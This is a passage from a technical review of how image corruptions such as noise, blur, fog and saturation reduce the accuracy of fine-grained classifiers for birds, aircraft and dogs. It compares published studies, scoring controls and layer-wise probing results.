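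The design also requires using the same classifier on clean and corrupted images. On FGVC-Aircraft, *H²EDL* (2026) reports that 46.2% of errors were predictions of an aircraft from the correct manufacturer after training with a hierarchy of labels, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Comparing one network's errors on clean images with the other's errors on corrupted images would mix the effects of training and corruption.

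### Random groups as a control

Scoring by broad group is more lenient than scoring by species, because every answer with the right species also has the right group. It can also be more lenient for reasons unrelated to what the classifier sees. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 models that answer questions about photographs of living things. Average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum, one of the broadest categories in biology, and 54.5% for the class, the next level down. But half the photographs showed chordates, so answering "Chordata" every time would score 50% for the phylum. After correction for guessing, the class score was higher, at 49.4% compared with 45.0% for the phylum.

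The bird example needs a similar correction. Suppose that its 200 species form 20 groups of ten. For any wrong answer, 199 species were available and nine of them belong to the correct group. If we shuffle the species into random groups of ten, the chance that the wrong answer falls inside the correct group is

$$\frac{9}{199} \approx 4.5\%.$$

This holds however the errors are distributed, as long as we average over many shuffles. With random groups, about 0.9 of the 20 clean errors and 2.3 of the 50 corrupted ones would stay within the correct group. Group accuracy would fall by 28.6 points, almost as much as species accuracy. With the real groups it falls by only 9 points, so leniency accounts for very little of the difference.

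The random groups must have the same sizes as the real ones. If one group contained 100 of the 200 species and the other ten contained ten each, 27% of errors would fall inside the correct group by chance, because most pairs of species that share a group would be in the large one.

Random groups also allow a second test, in which we restrict the classifier's choice for each photograph to ten species and take the one with the highest score. The ten are the correct species plus either its nine closest relatives or nine random species. Both versions use the same features and the same number of possible answers, so they differ mainly in how similar the classes are. Clean accuracy will still be lower among the relatives. We could match it by comparing easier groups of relatives with harder random groups, although few groups may overlap in accuracy.

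Neither test can tell whether the classifier missed a visible difference or the corruption erased it.

### Groups taken from a hierarchy

The results depend on which classes we group together. An obvious choice is to follow an existing hierarchy, such as the biological classification of birds or WordNet, a database that links words to more general and more specific ones.

Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023), in *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, used WordNet both to choose similar classes and to judge mistakes. They started from the word "cat", found nine kinds of cat that are also ImageNet classes, and collected about 50 pictures of each from a web search. They then tested existing ImageNet classifiers on these pictures and counted how many mistakes were *siblings*, classes with the same WordNet parent as the correct class.

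Accuracy and the sibling share measure different things. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, mislabelled 48 of 50 Angora cats, but 46 of its wrong answers were siblings. ResNet-50 mislabelled only five of 50 Siamese cats, and none of its wrong answers was a sibling. An accurate classifier makes so few mistakes that its sibling share is very noisy. For example, EfficientNet's sibling share of 100% on Siamese cats came from just two mislabelled pictures.

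The hierarchy also missed some obvious lookalikes. ResNet-50 made 49 mistakes on tiger cats, and none of the wrong answers was a WordNet sibling of the correct class, although 30 were "tabby cat" or "Egyptian cat". Every transformer in the study labelled some Egyptian cats as Mexican hairless dogs, which have similar ears and thin, nearly hairless bodies. A broad score based on WordNet would count that as a serious mistake, though the classes may well have been confused because they look alike. Groups based on appearance would avoid this problem, provided that they come from clean images and from a different network than the one under test, so that the classifier's own mistakes don't define which classes are similar.

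Lymperaiou and colleagues used web pictures, which have no clean originals for comparison, and did not corrupt any of them. Some of the pictures showed drawings or souvenirs of cats. The researchers left combining web pictures with artificial corruptions to future work.

### Broad scoring on degraded images

Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 19 artificial corruptions at five severities to CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five classes, and the researchers measured the share of mistakes that stayed within the correct group. By chance, that share would be 4 in 99, or 4.0%.

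Abreu and colleagues set out to compare training methods. They trained one network first on images altered to resemble a related class and then on ordinary images. At the highest severity, a larger share of this network's mistakes stayed in the correct group than of the standard network's on 15 of the 19 corruptions. At the lowest severity, the standard network had the largest such share on 11 of the 19, out of the three networks compared. This is close to the design above, but they did not use random groups or separate the increase in errors inside the groups from the increase outside them. The groups are also quite loose. One contains bicycles, buses and trains, which do not look much alike.

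A more recent study of animal photographs suggests that similarity between classes matters little. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) compared clean photographs of 96 species with camera-trap pictures, which are often blurred, dark or badly framed. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts whether they scored answers by species, genus or family. If species and family accuracy fall by the same amount, the number of errors within the correct family hasn't changed, so all the additional errors are outside it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the pictures were harder to read in general, not because the models failed to make fine distinctions.

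That is evidence against the simplest version of the similarity argument, but the comparison is not paired. The camera-trap pictures show different animals in different places, so a change in background or pose could lead models to choose answers from the wrong family. The number of errors within the family can also stay steady while individual answers change, if some correct answers become confusions with relatives and some earlier confusions with relatives become errors outside the family. Qwen3-VL 2B gave no answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions about camera-trap pictures, and each missing answer counted as an error at every level. Missing answers can't explain the result for the larger Qwen models, which failed to answer at most 3% of the time.

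The comparison between specialist and general models also depends on the measure. On species, BioCLIP, a specialist model for biology, fell from 89.0% to 71.0%, and the best general model fell from 56.5% to 34.2%. Zhou and colleagues regard these drops of 18.0 and 22.3 points as statistically indistinguishable. But BioCLIP looks much more robust by the share of its original score that it kept, which was 80%, compared with 61% for the general model.

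Another way to keep the dataset fixed is to check whether the classes with the closest neighbours suffer most. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) reports such a test on 50 classes of computer-generated birds under noise, blur and reduced contrast. The system certifies some of its predictions based on the bird parts it recognizes. If close neighbours made classes fragile, wrong certificates should become rarer as the distance to the nearest neighbour grows. The correlations between the two in three versions of the experiment were −0.13, −0.17 and +0.14. With 50 classes, correlations of that size could easily be chance. Wrong certificates are also only some of the system's errors, so the result doesn't support the similarity argument and is at most weak evidence against it.

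*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) also uses broad labels, but it tests whether a classifier still names the right broad class when it meets a subtype that was missing from its training, in photographs of normal quality. As of December 2026, no published study appears to combine paired corrupted images, fine and broad scores, and random groups of equal size. Such a study would not require training a new network, because anyone who has saved a bird classifier's predictions on clean and corrupted copies of CUB could rescore them with a list of groups.

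## Corrupted fine-grained test sets and their results

Researchers made most of the existing corrupted bird sets to test a method, such as a network that cleans up damaged photographs, and chose corruptions to suit that method. Nobody built any of the sets to find out whether similar classes are more fragile. Some published results can still be used to compare birds with broader classes, though this sometimes takes a little arithmetic.

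### Birds and ImageNet under the same corruptions

*URIE* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2020) puts an image-enhancement network in front of existing classifiers. The network takes in a corrupted photograph and outputs an altered one of the same size, which goes to a classifier trained only on clean images. One enhancement network can therefore serve many classifiers without retraining them.

URIE has to work without knowing which corruption it faces. Most of its layers contain two sets of filters that run side by side. One set uses instance normalization, which standardizes each signal within a single image and so removes much of the overall look that a corruption gives it. The other uses batch normalization, which standardizes across many images and so keeps the differences between them. If $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{bn}}$ are the two outputs, the layer mixes them as

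$$Y = A \cdot F_{\text{in}} + (1 - A)\cdot F_{\text{bn}}, \qquad A = \frac{e^{S_{\text{in}}}}{e^{S_{\text{in}}} + e^{S_{\text{bn}}}}.$$

A small network computes the scores $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{bn}}$ separately for each signal and each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over the image, so a foggy corner can be treated differently from a clear one.

Son and colleagues trained URIE to reduce the errors that a frozen ResNet-50 made when classifying URIE's output. The training images came from ImageNet, with the fifteen corruption types of Hendrycks and Dietterich applied at random strengths. They held back the four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for testing. They call the fifteen types "seen" and the four "unseen", but these labels apply only to URIE, because the classifiers had trained on neither group.

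They corrupted CUB and ImageNet in the same way and tested the same three network designs on both, so ImageNet serves as a general-class control for the bird images in CUB. Subtracting the gains they report for URIE from the accuracy with URIE gives the accuracy of the classifiers alone.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | Fifteen types | Points lost | Four extra types | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
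| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 70.0% | 29.6% | 40.4 | 39.0% | 31.0 |
| VGG-16 | CUB | 79.1% | 46.2% | 32.9 | 40.6% | 38.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 74.5% | 40.6% | 33.9 | 49.1% | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CUB | 84.6% | 49.5% | 35.1 | 47.2% | 37.4 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 45.9% | 30.0 | 53.8% | 22.1 |
| ResNet-101 | CUB | 85.0% | 51.9% | 33.1 | 46.7% | 38.3 |

Under the fifteen standard corruption types, accuracy did not clearly fall more on birds than on ImageNet. VGG-16 lost 7.5 points less on birds, and the two ResNets lost 1 to 3 points more. All three networks kept at least as large a share of their clean accuracy on birds as on ImageNet.

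Under the four extra corruption types, however, all three networks lost more accuracy on birds than on ImageNet, by 7.5 to 16.2 points, and retained a smaller share of their clean accuracy. ResNet-101 was 9 points more accurate on birds than on ImageNet with clean images, but 7 points less accurate under these corruptions. As in the earlier comparison of birds with ImageNet, the number of classes can't explain this.

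The four extra types did less damage than the standard fifteen on ImageNet, but slightly more on CUB. This may be because one of them, saturation, changes the strength of colours, which distinguish many bird species. None of the standard fifteen mainly affects colour, and the other three extra types closely resemble some of the fifteen. Measuring accuracy on each of the four types separately would test this guess.

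URIE raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the fifteen corruption types from 49.5% to 64.7% on CUB and from 40.6% to 55.1% on ImageNet, recovering 43% of the accuracy lost to corruption on each. URIE takes only the corrupted photograph as input and was never trained on CUB, so the corrupted bird photographs must still have contained information that the classifier did not use, and at least 43% of the loss on CUB was avoidable. Under the four extra types, URIE recovered only 21% of the loss on CUB and 29% on ImageNet. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.9 points on CUB and 1.6 on ImageNet.

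URIE helped much less with real fog. On photographs of 20 broad classes taken in haze, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.0% to 60.8%. Accuracy on a separate set of clear photographs was 97.9%.

### Birds, scenes and animals absent from training

A zero-shot classifier recognizes classes it has no training images for, using only a description of each. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022), in *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?*, tested such classifiers on corrupted versions of three datasets: CUB-C (200 bird species), SUN-C (717 kinds of scene) and AWA2-C (50 kinds of animal). All three use the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types at five severities and reserve the four extra types for tuning. Yucel and colleagues resized every image before corrupting it and adjusted the corruptions to suit the datasets, so a given severity may not match the same severity in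 ImageNet-C.

Their main model, ALE, describes each class by a list of attributes, 312 of them for birds. Its score for image $x$ and class $y$ is

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \phi(y),$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the image's feature vector from a frozen ResNet-101, $\phi(y)$ is the class's attribute vector and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. Training sets $W$ using classes that have photographs. The model can then score a new species from its attributes alone.

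With only new classes to choose from, ALE scored 54.5% on clean images of birds (CUB), 57.4% on scenes (SUN) and 62.0% on animals (AWA2). Noise reduced that accuracy by as much as 60% on CUB-C and SUN-C, while accuracy fell least overall on AWA2-C. In a harder version of the test, the model chose among both trained and new classes. For that version, the table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

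| Corruption | CUB-C, trained | SUN-C, trained | AWA2-C, trained | CUB-C, new | SUN-C, new | AWA2-C, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73% | 81% | 38% | 79% | 81% | 75% |
| Digital | 48% | 58% | 30% | 59% | 60% | 64% |
| Weather | 53% | 61% | 33% | 61% | 63% | 60% |
| Blur | 55% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 83% | 79% |

On the trained classes, corruption turned many more correct answers into errors for CUB's birds than for AWA2's animals, except under blur. The margin argument would predict this, because the animals are much easier to tell apart than the bird species. But AWA2 also has a quarter as many classes as CUB and far more images per class, about 750 compared with about 60. Yucel and colleagues credit AWA2's robustness mainly to the number of images per class.

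Two other comparisons in the table support their explanation. In every row, models lost a larger share of their correct answers on SUN-C than on CUB-C, even though SUN's scenes look less alike than CUB's birds. SUN has only about 20 images per class. The large difference between birds and animals also disappears for new classes, which have no training images in either dataset. However, accuracy on new animals was low to begin with. ALE named only 15.3% of them correctly on clean images, compared with 25.6% of the new birds, and it may have got those few right by narrow margins.

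LFGAA, a more accurate model that also fine-tunes its feature network, was more robust than ALE. Its losses were again smallest on AWA2-C, so changing the model didn't remove the difference between the datasets.

### Good-looking birds that classifiers get wrong

Restoration methods usually aim to make a damaged photograph look like its clean original. In 2023, Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Visual Recognition-Driven Image Restoration for Multiple Degradation with Intrinsic Semantics Recovery*, tested whether images that look better are also easier for a classifier to recognize. They added synthetic haze, noise and rain to the bird images in CUB, restored them with many methods, and passed the results to classifiers trained on clean bird images.

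One of their measures of visual quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the restored image and the original. Higher is better, and 3 decibels more means about half the error. The other measure, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Their own method, VRD-IR, trains a network to restore features that matter for recognition as well as pixels, without using any bird labels.

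| Corruption | Restoration method | PSNR | SSIM | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | AODNet | 13.3 | 0.64 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| Haze | EPRN | 14.4 | 0.69 | 12.1% | 25.9% |
| Haze | MPRNet | 18.8 | 0.80 | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Haze | VRD-IR | 17.6 | 0.78 | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| Noise | IRCNN | 25.5 | 0.71 | 27.0% | 43.4% |
| Noise | MPRNet | 26.7 | 0.78 | 25.2% | 42.5% |
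| Noise | VRD-IR | 26.4 | 0.77 | 32.0% | 50.3% |
| Rain | MPRNet | 28.5 | 0.88 | 74.3% | 82.0% |
| Rain | VRD-IR | 27.4 | 0.88 | 74.7% | 82.2% |

EPRN beat AODNet on both measures of image quality, but VGG-16 recognized only half as many birds in EPRN's images as in AODNet's. For all three corruptions, MPRNet produced the images closest to the originals, but VRD-IR's images were easier to classify.

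Fine-grained classes make this kind of mismatch likely. Suppose a method restores a 224 × 224 image of the tern described earlier perfectly, except that it makes the 8-pixel-wide mark on the head 0.3 too pale, so the bird looks like the wrong species. The mean squared error is only about 0.0001, which gives a PSNR of 39 decibels, far better than any in the table.

The type of corruption matters too. Restored images of noisy birds had a PSNR about 8 decibels higher than restored images of hazy ones, but ResNet-50 recognized far fewer of the birds in them. A restored hazy image can still have the wrong overall brightness, which lowers its PSNR without hiding any of the bird's markings, whereas removing noise tends to smooth small markings away. The haze and the noise may also have differed in strength, so the accuracies alone don't show which corruption makes birds harder to recognize.

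Son and colleagues had seen the same mismatch when they trained URIE to minimise pixel error instead of classification error. ResNet-50 then scored 58.4% on CUB under the fifteen standard corruption types, compared with 64.7% when URIE was trained on classification error, and its accuracy on clean birds fell by 8 points. They report in their supplement that training on pixel error produced images closer to the originals. The accuracies beside the image-quality scores are labelled "CUB" but match the main paper's ImageNet results, so the label is probably wrong. The methods rank in the same order on both datasets.

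Yang and colleagues also tested pedestrian detection and the matching of pictures of the same person, but neither task shows how much accuracy a classifier of broad classes would have lost under the same haze.

### More than one CUB-C

The name "CUB-C" refers to more than one set of images. Yucel and colleagues used it for their zero-shot benchmark, and other researchers have used it for corrupted bird images they made themselves, including images for training feature correction. Wang's study of partly corrupted datasets, described below, also uses its own corrupted bird images, on the grounds that nobody distributes a corrupted benchmark for CUB, Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft. However, Yucel and colleagues had announced a public release of their CUB-C four years earlier.

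Scores on these sets can't be pooled or ranked against each other. The sets differ in the type and strength of their corruptions, and in whether images are shrunk before or after corruption. The tasks differ too, since ResNet-50's 49.5% in Son and colleagues' test is the accuracy of a network trained on photographs of all 200 species, while ALE's scores include species absent from its training data. The clean photographs may also differ, because Son and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of CUB and Yucel and colleagues cite the 2011 edition.

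### Blur and noise in vision-language models

Besides the white-box attacks described earlier, Yu and colleagues blurred fine-grained images and added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They used three strengths of blur and three densities of noise, up to 15% of pixels. The models were Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which answer questions about images, and the team trained a linear probe on each one's frozen image features.

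| Dataset | Model | Clean | Strongest blur | Points lost | Densest noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.62% | 70.45% | 15.2 | 71.78% | 13.8 |
| CUB | InternVL3 | 69.41% | 40.00% | 29.4 | 56.28% | 13.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Qwen2.5-VL | 62.07% | 55.11% | 7.0 | 56.76% | 5.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | InternVL3 | 45.42% | 34.98% | 10.4 | 38.16% | 7.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.07% | 55.48% | 23.6 | 57.16% | 21.9 |
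| Stanford Dogs | InternVL3 | 73.90% | 43.00% | 30.9 | 49.33% | 24.6 |

The tests with blur and noise have no control dataset of general classes. Yu and colleagues included CIFAR-100 in the white-box attacks and in a test with misleading text, but not in these tests. The same probes might have lost just as much accuracy on blurred pictures of chairs and buses.

Accuracy loss on the three fine-grained datasets doesn't clearly follow class similarity. Some aircraft variants differ mainly in length, while many dog breeds differ in coat, colour and build, yet both models lost far more accuracy on the dogs. Part of the reason may be that the aircraft probes started with such low accuracy. A probe that is right 45% of the time has probably already failed on the hardest variants, and the ones it still gets right may have wide margins. Aircraft also tend to fill the frame, so a given blur removes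 less of their detail.

On the same bird photographs, InternVL3 lost about twice as many points as Qwen2.5-VL under the strongest blur, but about the same number under the densest noise. The birds were equally alike for both models, so at least part of the damage from blur depends on the features each model extracts.

Yu and colleagues also asked the models about the images directly. Multiple-choice questions offered classes from the same group, such as two albatross species, and true-or-false questions asked whether the image showed a particular class. The table compares the losses under the strongest blur, in percentage points.

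| Dataset | Model | Linear probe | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Qwen2.5-VL | 15.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| CUB | InternVL3 | 29.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.0 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | InternVL3 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| Stanford Dogs | Qwen2.5-VL | 23.6 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Stanford Dogs | InternVL3 | 30.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

InternVL3 lost almost no accuracy on true-or-false questions about birds, but it had little to lose, since it answered only 62.5% correctly on clean images, where guessing would score 50%. It may never have used the fine details that blur removes. By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about aircraft fell four times as much as its probe's. Under the densest noise, the losses on questions ranged from 0.4 points (InternVL3, true-or-false questions about birds) to 15.1 (Qwen2.5-VL, multiple-choice questions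 about dogs). How fragile a dataset appears can therefore depend heavily on the method used to get the model's answer.

Changing the flowers' colours in a flower dataset lowered Qwen2.5-VL's multiple-choice accuracy from 95.7% to 83.1%, while turning only the background grey lowered it to 94.0%. For dogs, the same changes lowered accuracy by 6.6 and 1.2 points. The model evidently relied on the object's own colour, so corruptions that change colours, such as saturation, could do particular harm to classes that differ in colour.

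### Sorting a partly corrupted collection

Unlabelled photographs are more likely to be damaged than labelled ones, because people have usually selected the labelled ones by hand. Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, studied the effect of corrupting some of the unlabelled images. The system gets clean, labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled pool that contains both those classes and new ones. It has to assign every image in the pool to a class, creating groups for the new classes. In the main experiments, a quarter of the pool was corrupted at severity 5, and the system had no information about which images were corrupted or which corruption was used.

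Wang's method, Robust-GCD, starts by estimating how much of the pool is corrupted. It measures six properties of each image, such as noise, sharpness and brightness, and computes $p_i$, roughly the share of clean labelled images that look at least as unusual as image $i$. For clean images, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should exceed 0.5. Corrupted images mostly have values near 0. With $N$ images in the sample, the estimated corrupted share is

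$$\hat\rho = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : p_i > 0.5\}}{0.5\,N}.$$

If 375 of 1,000 images exceed 0.5, the estimate is $1 - 375/500 = 25\%$.

To identify the corruption, the method next applies 18 corruption types at five severities to labelled images and looks for the combination that best matches the most suspicious images in the pool. A quick comparison of the six properties narrows the 90 candidates to eight, and a comparison of features then selects one. The method identified the right type in all 47 test pools and the right severity in 41.

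Robust-GCD then applies that corruption to the labelled images and trains on the corrupted copies with their original labels. New classes have no labels, so from the thirtieth epoch it also trains on corrupted copies of the images it has most confidently assigned to each new class. During the first half of training, it gives less weight to unlabelled images that look corrupted.

Wang compared the method with SimGCD, the existing sorting method whose noisy images were discussed earlier. Gaussian noise is the only corruption tested on all five datasets. The table gives accuracy over the whole pool.

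| Dataset | SimGCD, clean pool | SimGCD, a quarter noisy | Robust-GCD, a quarter noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 59.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.2% | 50.7% | 69.7% |
| CUB | 61.1% | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 49.7% | 34.4% | 45.4% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 54.6% | 38.2% | 41.3% |

SimGCD lost 32 to 38 points of accuracy on the CIFAR datasets but only 15 to 20 on the fine-grained ones, partly because it started with higher accuracy on CIFAR. If SimGCD had misclassified every noisy image and sorted the clean ones as well as before, its accuracy would have dropped by a quarter, to 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% on CUB. It dropped further because the noisy images also made SimGCD sort clean images less accurately, and this extra loss was larger on CIFAR-10 (13 points) than on CUB (5 points). SimGCD classified so few noisy images correctly on any dataset that its results can't show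 whether noise affects bird images more.

Robust-GCD classifies many corrupted images correctly, so it allows a better comparison. Wang tested nine corruptions on CIFAR-100 and all three fine-grained datasets. These are the averages over the nine corruptions, with the share of accuracy retained on corrupted images.

| Dataset | Known, clean | Known, corrupted | Retained | New, clean | New, corrupted | Retained |
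|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.9% | 61.0% | 74% | 67.6% | 43.3% | 64% |
| CUB | 65.6% | 52.1% | 79% | 55.7% | 37.2% | 67% |
| Stanford Cars | 72.3% | 61.8% | 85% | 41.7% | 31.6% | 76% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 60.7% | 50.4% | 83% | 42.6% | 33.9% | 80% |

Accuracy fell less on the birds, cars and aircraft than on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, both in percentage points and as a share of the original accuracy. This is probably largely because CIFAR-100 images are tiny, so severe corruption may leave little of an object visible. Fog lowered accuracy on known classes from 80.5% to 49.6% on CIFAR-100 but not on CUB, where accuracy was 65.4% on clear images and 66.6% on foggy ones. With Gaussian noise, however, Robust-GCD retained 72% to 73% of its accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100, CUB and Stanford Cars.

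The clean and corrupted images in each pool are different photographs chosen at random, and every result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. Robust-GCD also trains on the corruption it is tested on, so its results better indicate how much evidence survives in the images than how fragile an ordinary classifier is. The results on foggy birds, for example, fit the earlier calculation that fog makes a tern's head mark fainter without erasing it.

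The method depends on finding a close match for the corruption. When Wang tested this by leaving glass blur out of the 18 types, Robust-GCD classified none of the blurred CUB images of known classes correctly. Fitting a new artificial corruption to the pool raised accuracy on these images to 47.8%.

### Do similar classes lose more?

Corruption lowers accuracy more on similar classes in some but not all of these tests. The best comparisons are between CUB and ImageNet, because both contain photographs of reasonable size. In the concept-based classifiers described earlier, severe corruption lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points more on birds than on ImageNet. Son and colleagues' networks had a similar extra loss on birds under the four additional corruptions, but hardly any under the standard fifteen.

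The two studies' results may differ because their networks were trained differently. The concept-based classifiers used a frozen CLIP encoder that was not trained to distinguish bird species. Son and colleagues used classifiers trained on bird images, which could widen the margins between species. The studies also differed in corruption severity, since the comparison of concept-based classifiers used only the highest level.

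Of the remaining differences between CUB and ImageNet, CUB's small number of training images per class could exaggerate classifiers' fragility on birds, while ImageNet's larger number of classes and many dog breeds could hide it. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to correct for them.

The comparisons with CIFAR-100 and AWA2 are weaker. Small images probably inflate the losses on CIFAR-100, and plentiful training images probably reduce those on AWA2, so the birds look robust compared with CIFAR-100 and fragile compared with AWA2. The blur and noise results of Yu and colleagues have no general-class control, so they can't show whether similar-looking classes reduce robustness.

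The strongest evidence that bird classification is more fragile therefore comes from the four extra corruptions, where ResNet-101 went from 9 points better on birds to 7 points worse. Even that result might reflect the importance of colour for birds more than narrow margins between species. Applying the double scoring described earlier to saturation and blur separately would help distinguish these explanations.

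## What early layers preserve and what they can tell apart

The outputs of a network's first layers change less under corruption than those of later layers, and three methods from 2026 try to make classifiers more robust by selecting or protecting early filters. It is less clear whether this helps with similar classes, since an early layer may be stable either because it responds reliably to a bird's markings or because it hardly responds to them.

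### Stability and discriminability

A layer is *stable* if corruption changes its features only slightly. Its *discriminability* is how well its features separate the classes. Measuring stability requires only pairs of clean and corrupted images, while measuring discriminability also requires class labels.

A layer can be perfectly stable and have no discriminability. If a layer outputs the number 1 for every image, fog can't change the output, so the feature shift is always zero. But a classifier that receives only this number has to give every photograph the same answer, which is right 0.5% of the time if there are 200 equally common species. Its accuracy is the same in fog, so its robustness gap is also zero. A small shift or gap is therefore desirable only if the classifier is accurate on clear images.

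Averaging gives a more realistic example. In the earlier case of two terns, an 8 × 8 pixel mark on the head differed in brightness by 0.3 between the species, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 per pixel. One feature might average the brightness over the mark, and another over an 80 × 80 pixel square around the whole bird. If noise is the only source of variation, the two features compare as follows.

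| Feature | Typical shift from noise | Difference between species | Fisher ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the mark | 0.05 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.1% |
| Average over the bird | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 38% |

The second feature is ten times as stable but nearly useless for telling the terns apart.

The *Fisher ratio* compares the distance between classes with the scatter within them. For one feature and two classes with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, it is

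$$J = \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

If both classes are normally distributed with the same variance, a boundary halfway between their means has an error rate of $\Phi(-\sqrt{J/2})$, which is the earlier two-class formula written in terms of $J$.

A common measure of how well a layer separates many classes divides the variance between classes by the variance within them. This ratio can miss a loss of separation between similar classes. Suppose a feature averages 0 for one tern species, 0.5 for another and 10 for fire engines, with a scatter of 0.1 in each class. If a corruption moves both tern averages to 0.25, a classifier can only guess between the terns from this feature, but the ratio for all three classes falls by just 0.2%. To detect the damage, we have to compute the ratio separately for each pair of similar classes.

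A *linear probe* tests discriminability more directly. We freeze the network, train a linear classifier on the features of one layer and measure its accuracy on new images. Training the probe on clean images and testing it on corrupted ones shows how well the boundaries learned from clean images still separate the classes. A probe trained on corrupted images shows how much class information a linear classifier can still extract from the layer. If a corruption adds the same offset to every image's features, the first probe may fail while the second loses no accuracy.

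### Why probes do better on later layers

Each layer receives the image only through the layers before it, so a network can lose information about the class with depth but never gain any. If $Y$ is the class and $z_l$ the full output of the network at depth $l$, then

$$I(Y; z_{l+1}) \le I(Y; z_l),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the class. If the first layer discards the mark on a tern's head, no later layer can recover it.

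Probes nevertheless tend to do better on later layers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two lines of earlier work that together explain why. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes as a diagnostic tool, found that classes become easier to separate linearly with depth. Other researchers reconstructed images from features and found that shallow layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper layers preserve content that varies less with changes to the image. The early layers may therefore contain the tern's mark, but its position varies between photographs and it is mixed with pose and lighting, so a linear probe can't use it.

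Later layers can separate textures better than early layers, even though early layers are supposed to specialize in texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes on an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks to sort generated textures into classes. The probes did best on the deep layer in every network except iGPT, where they did best on the middle layer.

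Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, the largest study of this kind. They compared the final layer's output, the usual choice, with the best position anywhere in the network, including positions inside a layer. The table gives their results on three fine-grained datasets for one size of each model.

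| Model | Aircraft, final output | Gain at best position | Flowers, final output | Gain at best position | Pets, final output | Gain at best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 49.6% | 6.2 | 89.9% | 5.4 | 85.4% | 4.8 |
| DINOv2 | 70.3% | 6.5 | 99.6% | 0.1 | 91.4% | 1.4 |
| DINOv3 | 78.9% | 4.1 | 99.7% | 0.0 | 94.8% | 0.0 |
| AIMv2 | 74.1% | 3.8 | 99.6% | 0.0 | 95.1% | 0.6 |

For each model, the gain on aircraft was above that model's average gain over the 18 datasets, which ranged from 1.7 to 4.4 points across models. Some information about aircraft variants was therefore easier to use at another position in the network than at the final output. AIMv2's best position for aircraft was inside its final layer, so the best position is not always in an earlier layer. The gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose each best position by its accuracy on the test images.

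They also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five types of corruption. As severity rose, the best position moved to shallower layers, and its advantage over the final output grew. This is direct evidence that corruption can make the final layer a worse choice than an earlier one, although only for ten broad classes. The best positions across the study were generally in the second half of the network, so the evidence doesn't favour the very first layers. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the target dataset, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers, so a network fine-tuned on birds might gain little from an earlier layer.

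### Keeping the most stable filters

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured stability one channel at a time. A channel is the output of a single filter across the whole image. If $z_{l,k}$ is channel $k$ of layer $l$ for a clean image $x$, and $\hat z_{l,k}$ is the same channel for the corrupted image $\hat x$, its distortion ratio is

$$D = \frac{\|z_{l,k} - \hat z_{l,k}\|}{\|x - \hat x\|}.$$

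They call a feature robust if $D$ is below a chosen threshold. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large share of features were robust after the first stage, and the share fell steadily with depth. The pattern was similar for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

The ratio doesn't use class labels, so the constant feature from earlier would get a perfect score of zero. A later layer can score badly because it amplifies small differences in its input, including those that separate similar classes.

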